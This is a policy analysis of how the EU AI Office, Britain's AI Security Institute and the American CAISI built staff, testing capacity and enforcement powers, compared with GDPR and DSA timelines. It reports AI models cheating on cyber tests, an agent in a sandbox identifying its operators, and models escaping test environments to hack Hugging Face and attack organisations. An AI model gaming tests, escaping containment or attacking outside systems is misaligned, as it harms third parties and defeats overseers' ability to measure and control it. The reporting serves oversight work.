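The EU AI Office's safety unit got its head, Matthieu Delescluse, 18 months later. He has two decades of experience in digital policy, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Hiring the lead scientific adviser took even longer. The Commission first looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*, then took applications until December 2024. Euronews (2025) found that the post was still empty in May 2025, despite dozens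 of applications.

News of an appointment came at the end of July 2026, about 19 months after the deadline and 25 months after Agence Europe's report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named the adviser as Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. Abate works on verifying and controlling systems whose behaviour is partly random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

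British public appointments, mostly part-time seats on the boards of public bodies, offer a rough comparison because they are also timed from the closing date to the announcement. They took 203 days on average in 2022–23, according to Civil Service World's *Delays to non-exec appointments deterring good candidates, NAO warns*. The government's own limit was 90 days, and auditors criticised the delay. The AI Office took nearly three times the British average.

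According to the job advertisement, the adviser would focus on testing and evaluating general-purpose models. During the vacancy, the office oversaw the writing of the Code of Practice, and the rules for those models began to apply. Petropoulos and Reddel had warned in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified adviser. That fear was at least partly wrong, since the safety unit grew to around 40 people before Abate arrived. It is harder to tell whether a respected scientist would have attracted better candidates or attracted them sooner.

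### Britain's faster growth

When Ian Hogarth arrived to chair the British taskforce in June 2023, the technology department employed one researcher who worked on frontier AI. The researcher had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join.

| Date | Technical staff |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 |
| February 2024 | 23 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 |
| August 2025 | About 90, out of about 250 staff |

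The May 2024 figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and the August 2025 figure comes from Transformer. The institute may well be larger now, because its budget has grown.

The Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023) measured progress by the team's combined years of experience, which had risen from three to more than 50 in 11 weeks. A few senior hires can produce that increase, so it doesn't measure how many tests the team could run.

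Britain added about three technical staff a month at first and about four a month between May 2024 and August 2025. The EU AI Office's safety unit grew by fewer than two people a month over its first two years, and not all of them are technical. This comparison slightly understates EU hiring, because the Commission also hired 27 technology specialists in 2024, some of whom may work in other units.

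### Why Brussels hired more slowly

Low pay is usually blamed for the scarcity of technical experts in government, and it is part of the reason. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. The British institute can exceed normal civil service pay and has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 (roughly $195,000), while the main American federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. Pay explains less of the difference between London and Brussels, especially after tax.

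Rules on nationality probably matter more. Everyone the AI Office employs must be an EU citizen, and the Commission is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities among its staff. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small. The British institute says it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. American federal agencies normally require citizenship too (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*, 2025), but the United States has far more AI specialists among its own citizens.

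Brussels's location also makes hiring harder. Pal finds that sought-after European specialists often move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. Britain had Google DeepMind in London, and in May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there. The AI Office's latest posts are all in Brussels.

Recruitment by the AI Office takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. The British taskforce assembled its first research team in 11 weeks, less time than the British civil service takes on average to hire one person. It did this partly by borrowing people. Its research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford, and the two founders of a partner organisation joined on secondment.

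Security clearance hinders hiring more in Britain and the United States than in the EU. The chair of Britain's Public Accounts Committee (2024) warned that slow vetting leads some candidates to choose jobs that do not require it. Clearance cannot explain the EU's slow hiring, because the AI Office's job advertisement asks for character references and does not mention clearance.

The British taskforce credited its mission for its success in hiring. It described its recruits as some of the hardest people in the world to hire and said they had come to change how society deals with the risks of AI. The taskforce's account of its own appeal is weak evidence, but several recruits did leave well-paid jobs in industry, such as Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The AI Office also attracted such people, including Simon Möller from Google, so a sense of purpose probably helped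 both.

Britain's taskforce also started with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the AI Office. Two institutions are too few to show how much each difference contributed. Money and nationality seem the most important, because each limits hiring however attractive the job is.

### What can change within months

Governments can fill technical posts fastest by borrowing people. Secondments and part-time appointments need no new pay scale, and universities can often spare a researcher for a year. But borrowing staff from a company that the institution will test or regulate creates conflicts of interest.

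A government can relax some recruitment rules almost as fast. Two months after President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) allowed agencies to hire for several AI-related occupations without the usual rating and ranking of applicants. The EU could also act quickly on nationality. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, thinks the balance of nationalities among staff is a political preference rather than a written rule. EU staff regulations also allow the Commission to make exceptions to the citizenship requirement.

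EU pay would take much longer to change, because Parliament and the Council would have to amend the legislation that sets the scales. Opening an office elsewhere falls somewhere in between, and Britain announced its San Francisco office 11 months after Hogarth arrived. Background checks for staff who will handle weapons secrets are slow for good reasons, but new staff can sometimes begin on unclassified work.

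### The American recruits of 2024

Biden's order also started a government-wide drive to recruit AI specialists. The White House counted more than 150 recruits by April 2024 and more than 250 by October, 12 months after the order. That is as many as the British institute employed in August 2025, but the recruits were spread across many agencies, and some were building AI tools for public services rather than testing models for dangerous capabilities.

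Three months later, on 20 January 2025, the new president, Donald Trump, froze federal hiring for most vacant civilian posts. He later extended the freeze until mid-October. Another order, in February, called for a plan under which agencies would hire no more than one person for every four who left. When the freeze ended, each agency had to set up a committee to approve every vacancy, the Congressional Research Service reports.

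Between January 2025 and January 2026, 386,826 people left the federal workforce and about 122,000 joined, according to Fortune (2026). Most of those who left resigned or retired, but thousands were on probation, having spent less than a year in their jobs. Many of the AI specialists hired in 2024 were also on probation, which made them easier to dismiss than longer-serving staff. There seems to be no official count of how many of these specialists remain. The testing centre at NIST, which had recruited during the same period, also lost some staff.

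OPM now aims for an average time-to-hire of 80 days in 2026 and 2027. An agency can meet that target while employing fewer experts each year, because the average covers only people who start the job. It also excludes vacancies that a committee refuses to fill.

### How departures limit the size of a team

A team stops growing when as many people leave each year as join. If it hires H people a year and a share q of its staff leaves each year, its size settles at:

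H ÷ q

A team that each year hires 24 people and loses 20% of its staff levels off at 120 people. If it loses 40%, it levels off at 60. Halving the departure rate therefore increases its eventual size as much as doubling recruitment, and it leaves the team with more experienced people.

Early departures are common in government. The Federation of American Scientists found that in the 2023 fiscal year, before the recent cuts, 33,802 federal employees quit within a year of starting. Institutions also recruit from each other. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the British institute in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved in the opposite direction.

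The AI Office will lose more staff because of its new contracts, which last one year at first and can be extended to six years in total. Anyone who joins in 2027 and stays for the full term will have to leave in 2033 unless they find another kind of post in the EU institutions.

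## Building the capacity to test AI models

Government experts cannot test a model until they have access to it, computing power, a secure place to work, test tasks, and human results for comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the taskforce it grew out of had enough of this within nine months to start testing unreleased models. AISI took another 22 months to publish a broad account of its findings, and by then some of its tests were becoming too easy for the models.

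### What testers need

| Requirement | Purpose | How a government gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | To test it before release and without its safeguards | Negotiate with the developer, or require it by law |
| Computing power | To let the model work on long tasks | Buy it |
| Secure facilities | To protect company secrets and contain the model | Buy them, then learn to run them |
| Test tasks | To measure skills in fields such as cyber security and biology | Buy, borrow or build them |
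| Human baselines | To compare a model's score with people's | Pay people to do the same tasks |
| People to read the results | To work out what a score means | Hire them, then let them learn by doing |

A released chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only that version can't easily tell whether the model lacks a skill or is refusing to use it. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), testers also need a version that has not learned to refuse, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and the means to train the model further. They need conversations with the developer's engineers and enough time before release. AISI negotiated early access to models, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 shows that it often still lacked the means to train them further.

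Computing power is easier to get, though the amount needed keeps growing. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and a model allowed to use more of them on a task often does better. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it compares models on its basic cyber tests, and up to 100 million in its attack simulations, where scores were still rising at that limit.

A government can buy test tasks from specialists or use public ones. AISI's first tests took thousands of hours to build, according to Ilott and Leung, but in November 2024 AISI released dozens of tests that anyone can run.

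A model's raw score means little without a human baseline. On AISI's biology questions, people with a doctorate or similar experience scored 38%. Without that figure, a model's score of 50% would look mediocre. Testers can pay experts to set a baseline, but long tasks take up a lot of the experts' time. As of May 2026, AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its basic cyber tasks and had few timings for the six longest. It relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

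Testers mostly have to learn how to get a model to do its best. AISI spent two weeks improving the software that gives one model its tools and instructions, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A less experienced team might have reported the lower score in good faith. Testers also need to know how real attackers work, so that they can judge whether success on a task would help someone cause harm outside the laboratory.

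AISI designs its tests and drafts the structure of its report before it receives a model, and this preparation takes up most of the lead time. In 2024 it aimed to finish a round of light, automated tests in one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and expected the most thorough tests to take several weeks.

### Britain's published results

Companies promised access to their models in 2023. The taskforce's demonstrations that November were meant to show politicians the risks and were not rigorous tests. In February 2024, when testing of unreleased models was under way, the institute said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it could not evaluate every model companies released. It chose models partly by how much computing power their developers had used to train them.

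AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, 12 months after the taskforce's announcement. They covered models that were already public and showed that even basic tricks could get around the models' safeguards. AISI also announced the public release of Inspect, its testing software. The results of pre-deployment tests are harder to publish because they can contain company secrets or information useful to an attacker, so publication dates make a testing body look slower than it is.

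The *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out 31 months after the taskforce's announcement and drew on tests of more than 30 systems. AISI used automatically graded questions, longer written tasks, simulated computer networks, expert attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person. It normally ran each task ten times per model. The table shows the best results at the start and end of the period.

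| Test | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone new to the profession | Under 9% | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself | Under 5% | Over 60% |

The best models scored about 60% higher than the human experts on the biology questions, getting roughly 61% correct. In a separate study, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan, compared with people who had only the internet. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. It warned that controlled tests may not predict real-world performance, and that it may have underestimated what the models could do.

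Four months later it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI published the results within two weeks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set of tests, the model had to find hidden pieces of text by exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other main test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

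The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once given access, but could not say how it would do against good defences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. But two equally skilled models could both be dangerous, and a few weeks without a catastrophe after a release are weak evidence that they are safe.

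### American tests and European contracts

The American centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That month CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said developers frequently gave it models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities. As described, this is better access than AISI reported having five months earlier.

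The centre's published tests show less of this capacity, because the best-known ones covered Chinese models that anyone could download. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation 36 days later. CAISI used eight tests, most of them public, to compare the model's cyber, software, science and mathematics skills with those of American and Chinese rivals. Kimi scored 40% on one set of cyber tasks, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but came within about three points of GPT-5 on a difficult science test. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

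Public tests cost little, and other researchers can repeat them. AISI's private tests are better suited to finding dangerous skills, but outsiders have to trust its account of those tests. The American centre has since stopped publishing its research. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

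The EU started with the legal right to evaluate general-purpose models and set out to buy the tests. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the value of the AI Office's tender at €9.08 million, divided into six lots. Five lots cover different risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber attacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- wider effects on society

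The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice asks contractors for the first five lots to hold workshops on how harm could occur, build new tests that stay private to the Commission, and add existing public tests. These contractors must also be available for more demanding work, such as studies of how much a model helps people. The sixth lot pays for software and cloud support to test AI agents.

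The notice treats 2 August 2025 as a future date, so at least six months probably passed between the tender and the news of the winners. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI announced on 2 February 2026 that its consortium had won the weapons lot. In *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, the consultancy Technopolis Group announced the same month that it would work on effects on society.

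The weapons contract runs for three years, until about early 2029, and FAR.AI gave no date for delivering the first tests. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers six months after the announcement, so the contractors had little time to prepare anything by then. The new tests will be private, so outsiders may never learn exactly when the office could first run them.

Buying tests also leaves governments dependent on the same few suppliers. SecureBio, which will build the EU's biology tests, had already won a contract from the American centre (SecureBio, 2026). Sharing a supplier saves time, but if SecureBio overlooks a danger, both governments could miss it. The AI Office also can't buy all the expertise it needs, because its own staff will have to judge whether a result justifies restricting a model.

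### Why testing capacity wears out

A test stops being useful for measuring progress when the best models solve nearly all of it. This has already happened to some of AISI's cyber tests. In May 2026, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the basic set on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI could still compare models, but only by limiting them to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit success rates were too high to estimate how long a task the models could handle. AISI was already building harder simulations with active defenders.

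A test can also leak. Developers train models on internet text that may include published questions and answers, so a model can score well by remembering them. AISI keeps its methods confidential, but even a private test can leak if the developer records what testers type, so AISI has asked companies to guarantee that they will not keep such records. In July 2026 NIST unveiled a platform that grades models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Fresh data should make memorised answers less of a problem, but somebody has to keep producing it.

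Even good test results can go out of date, because developers keep changing a model while outsiders test it, and often after its release. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview within weeks of publishing its first results. The new version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck, but AISI concluded that updates to the same model can change its capabilities. Testers can work on an early version and risk missing a late improvement, wait for the final version and have less time, or test both, which takes more work.

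Better safeguards also make testing slower, so a team of the same size can now check fewer models. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to defeat one system's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to defeat those of another system released six months later.

The facilities also need renewing. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent confined to an isolated part of its research platform had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. On 1 October, after the incident in which its own agents took unintended actions, AISI described changes to its security and said more work remained. It had also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so its staff can't rely on a score without checking how the model got it.

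Much of what a government builds early lasts. AISI still uses Inspect, and its staff know how to write new tests and negotiate with developers. But a government that built cyber tests in 2023 and then stopped would learn little from them about how two leading models in 2026 differ.

Suppose a test takes b months to build and stays useful for u months. To have a working test at all times, an institute needs an average of this many replacements in progress:

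b ÷ u

If a test takes six months to build and stays useful for 12, the institute needs a team working on replacements half the time. If models improve faster and the test stays useful for only three months, the institute needs two teams working full time for each kind of danger it wants to measure.

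## From legal powers to the first penalties

The European Commission gained the power to penalise developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. In the four months since, it has sent them questions but has not opened a formal case, ordered a change or imposed a fine. Under two earlier EU laws, regulators took 7 to 30 months to fine a large technology company for the first time.

### The data protection law

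The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may do with information about people. National regulators enforce it and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Unlike the AI Office, they had that power from the day the law applied. The table counts complete months.

| Event | Date | Months since proposal | Months since application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the GDPR | 25 January 2012 | 0 | |
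| Signature | 27 April 2016 | 51 | |
| GDPR applies | 25 May 2018 | 76 | 0 |
| France fines Google €50 million | 21 January 2019 | 83 | 7 |
| Ireland fines Twitter €450,000 | 15 December 2020 | 106 | 30 |
| Ireland fines Meta €1.2 billion | 22 May 2023 | 135 | 59 |

France was quick partly because it could act alone. Campaigners complained about Google within days of the law taking effect. Ireland would normally have handled the case because Google had its European headquarters in Dublin, but the French regulator found that the Dublin office did not yet make the relevant decisions.

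### Why the Irish cases took years

A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one data protection regulator, the lead authority, in the country where it has its main European office. For Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and now Google, that country is Ireland. A cross-border case goes through four steps.

1. The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision.
2. It sends the draft to the other national regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object.
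3. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute.
4. The lead authority issues a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

| Irish case | Inquiry opened | Months to draft | Months from draft to announcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | January 2019 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| WhatsApp | December 2018 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
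| Meta | August 2020 | 22 | 10 | 32 |

Most of the time passed before regulators in other countries saw a draft. The Irish regulator had fewer than 150 staff at the end of 2020 and was responsible for many of the world's largest technology companies. It also had to let each company comment before it finished a draft. Meta went to court to stop the inquiry into its data transfers, and the case delayed the inquiry by about eight months.

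The disputes between regulators took less time and made the penalties much larger. Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but the fine was €225 million after the board's ruling. In the Meta case, Ireland had proposed no fine, and the board told it to impose one.

### Unpaid fines and the 2025 regulation

By the end of 2025 the Irish regulator had imposed about €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million of that, or 0.5%. Companies appealed against most of the large fines, and in Ireland they do not have to pay until a court has confirmed the fine.

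Appeals can be slow. France's highest administrative court upheld the Google fine after 16 months. WhatsApp challenged the board's ruling at the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in December 2022 without considering whether the ruling was correct. WhatsApp's right to bring the case was still undecided in March 2025, 42 months after the fine, when an adviser to the EU's top court gave an opinion on it.

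The Commission proposed a regulation to speed up cross-border cases in July 2023, 61 months after the GDPR first applied. Parliament and the Council adopted it in late 2025, and it will apply from April 2027. It normally gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. The three Irish drafts in the table each took more than 15 months but no more than 27, the maximum under the new rules. The regulation may therefore prevent the worst delays without making big cases much faster than these three.

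### The AI Office gets its powers

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Parliament had not yet voted on the Act. It took another 30 months for the office to gain its enforcement powers, which Lawfare describes as a sequence of increasingly severe measures.

1. The office can demand documents and information.
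2. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. If it finds a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also impose fines, up to the limits in the Act. If a developer offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can instead make them legally binding and close the case without a fine. This should be faster than proving a breach, because the developer has no reason to appeal against its own offer.

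The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks. An alert can also lead to an evaluation. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and announced the members 11 months later (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), two months before the powers began.

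The panel gives the office access to people it could not employ. Office staff must be EU citizens, but the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States as members. Most members work at universities. They serve renewable two-year terms, and no country may have more than three members. Because so few people have this expertise, some members have several roles. Alessandro Abate is also the office's lead scientific adviser. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which leads the consortium building the office's weapons tests. Members publish declarations of interest.

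### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This was 22 days after its powers began, 31 months after the office was created and 64 months after the Commission proposed the Act. Some accounts give 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

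Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says those with the most powerful models were also asked about their additional duties. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the recipients. Some developers received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

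The Commission sent a separate set of requests, about copyright, to more than 30 companies. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company then risks a fine for not answering.

The law firm WSGR reports that the office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal discussion with the developer, and uses formal powers if that does not resolve its concerns.

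### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The rules on systemic risk were meant to address events like these, which became public just before the office's powers began.

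The Commission's public statements soon became sterner. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should get their house in order, that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Enforceable" would have been more accurate, because the Commission had only just begun asking questions.

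On 9 October the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting that day to discuss loss of control over AI models. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

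Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that both companies have replied and the Commission is assessing their answers. She cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January, five or six months after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Office has used its powers for the first time but has not yet made a binding decision.

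The Commission may have trouble proving a breach because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. If the Commission fines either company, that company would have an obvious ground for appeal, and the courts could take years to rule on it.

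### Whether the GDPR is a good guide

Both laws are EU regulations that regulators have to enforce against, among others, large foreign companies, which can afford to contest every step. Under both laws, a regulator has to hear a company before punishing it. The AI Office is about as small as the Irish regulator was in 2020.

The American government has become more hostile to EU fines since the early GDPR cases. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets. The Commission therefore has a stronger political reason for caution than the French regulator had in 2019.

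The main difference is that the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models centrally, so it doesn't have to send drafts to 27 regulators or wait for a board to settle their disputes. Lawfare expects this to avoid the fragmentation that slowed GDPR enforcement. It may save less time than that suggests, though, because the stages after the draft took a quarter to a third of the total time in the three Irish cases. The rest was investigation, which the AI Office also has to do.

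Central enforcement has two other advantages. The Commission has no financial interest in being lenient, whereas critics saw such an interest in Ireland, which earns a lot of tax revenue from the companies it supervises. The Commission should also find it easier to collect fines, because a company that appeals normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

The AI Office has far fewer companies to supervise than the GDPR regulators do, so it can concentrate on the developers of the most powerful models. But having fewer companies also makes an early first fine less likely. The GDPR covers millions of organisations, and some simple cases finished quickly, such as the one in which a Portuguese hospital was fined €400,000 in 2018. The AI Office doesn't have as many simple cases to bring against developers of general-purpose models.

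Its workload is growing too. Under the Digital Omnibus, the office also supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. It enforces the Act's bans and AI-content labelling rules for these systems.

### The Digital Services Act as a closer match

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. The Commission itself supervises those that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month, and national authorities supervise the smaller ones. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists requests for information and the opening of an investigation among the steps in a case, much as under the AI Act. This makes the DSA a better reference class for the AI Office than the GDPR.

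The first very large platforms' duties under the DSA began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. This first DSA fine came 27 months after the duties began and 23 months after the case opened. The Commission later fined the shopping site Temu and then, on 20 July 2026, fined AliExpress €550 million (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*). By then, AliExpress had been subject to the same duties for 34 months.

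The table shows when the AI Office would reach its first fine if it took as long as each of these cases.

| Case | Months from powers to fine | Same interval from 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, GDPR (France) | 7 | March 2027 |
| X, DSA (Commission) | 27 | November 2028 |
| Twitter, GDPR (Ireland) | 30 | February 2029 |
| AliExpress, DSA (Commission) | 34 | June 2029 |
| Meta, GDPR (Ireland) | 59 | July 2031 |

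The two DSA cases suggest a first AI Act fine between late 2028 and mid-2029, at least 90 months after the Commission proposed the Act. If that fine were for the Hugging Face breach, it would come more than two years after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and the models involved would probably be obsolete by then.

This estimate could be too early. It comes from cases that ended in a fine, and leaves out any that are still open or that the Commission settled or dropped. Lawfare also points out that the DSA team had more staff and years of experience enforcing competition law. X's breaches were relatively easy to check, since they concerned paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. It is technically harder to judge whether a developer properly assessed the risk that an AI agent would escape.

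The estimated date could also be too late. The Commission has now completed several DSA cases, and a serious incident can lead it to prioritise a case. So far, the AI Office is roughly keeping pace with the DSA team, which opened its case against X less than four months after X's DSA duties began.

The Commission can also use the DSA against AI products. In January 2026, seven months before its AI Act powers began, it opened a DSA investigation into X over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In August it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's limit for these developers. However, it regulates the service people use and gives the Commission no comparable power to recall a model.

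### Whether companies comply before anyone is fined

If companies change their conduct because a penalty is possible, the date of the first fine matters less. The Code of Practice offers some evidence that they do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it voluntarily. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

The Commission has given companies a reason to sign by promising to trust signatories more and to send other developers more requests for information. But several signatories already had safety policies, so they may have signed up to what they were already doing.

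The summaries of training data are a better test, because the law specifically requires companies to publish them and anyone can check whether they have. The requirement began to apply in August 2025. A year later many developers had published little or nothing, according to Euractiv, and the Commission sent its copyright requests to those that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions. Some developers may not have been required to publish yet, since models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. Even so, many developers did not publish full summaries despite the prospect of enforcement.

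The GDPR had an immediate effect that faded. Garrett Johnson and two colleagues tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 websites. The number per site fell by 15% in the week after the law took effect, but it had returned to about its earlier level by the end of 2018, before the first large fine. Use of such suppliers was growing anyway, so the rebound does not prove that websites had stopped complying, but it is what one would expect if companies had prepared for strict enforcement and then saw little of it.

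A fine can change a company's conduct even while the company contests it. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed measures to correct the breaches for which X had been fined €120 million, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X was also asking a court to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

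Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Experience with the DSA suggests that early investigations can do this without early fines. According to Lawfare, platforms took the DSA more seriously once they saw the Commission request information and publish preliminary findings, although the Commission fined nobody in the first year.

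### Orders can be much faster than fines

A fine punishes a company after the event, so to stop a dangerous model a regulator needs to be able to issue an order quickly. Regulators have done this under the GDPR. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The authority did not have to wait for a lead authority, because OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

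Ireland's regulator has also acted quickly. In August 2024 it asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice.

Both regulators were applying a law that had been in force for years, and neither had to show that a model could cause a catastrophe. The AI Office could restrict a model if it found that the developer had broken the Act. To act solely because a model was dangerous, it would need evidence of a serious systemic risk. It hired contractors to build many of the necessary tests only in early 2026.

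## Whether a crisis speeds up institution building

The lead-time argument assumes that governance takes about as long to build in an emergency as at any other time. Critics can reply that governments act quickly once a danger is plain, and history partly supports them. American and European governments created five institutions after four famous crises. Four were doing their main job within 12 to 46 months, but the fifth, the US Department of Homeland Security, failed its first big test in month 47. In 2026 the American and British governments announced new measures within weeks or months of alarming AI incidents, but most of the results visible by December came from existing staff and institutions.

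### Five institutions built after crises

The table counts complete months from the trigger.

| Institution | Trigger | Law | Opening | Working capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | 9 | 11 | 12 (first launch) |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 2 | 5 | 14 (federal screeners at nearly all airports) |
| Department of Homeland Security | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 14 | 17 | Not by month 47 (Hurricane Katrina) |
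| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 22 | 34 | 46 (first penalty) |
| Bank supervision by the European Central Bank (ECB) | Euro summit, 29 June 2012 | 15 | 28 | 28 (took over the largest banks) |

The Army responded to Sputnik by putting the first American satellite into orbit in January 1958, eight months before NASA existed. NASA launched a Moon probe ten days after opening, but the Air Force had built it. NASA's first astronaut flew in May 1961, 43 months after Sputnik.

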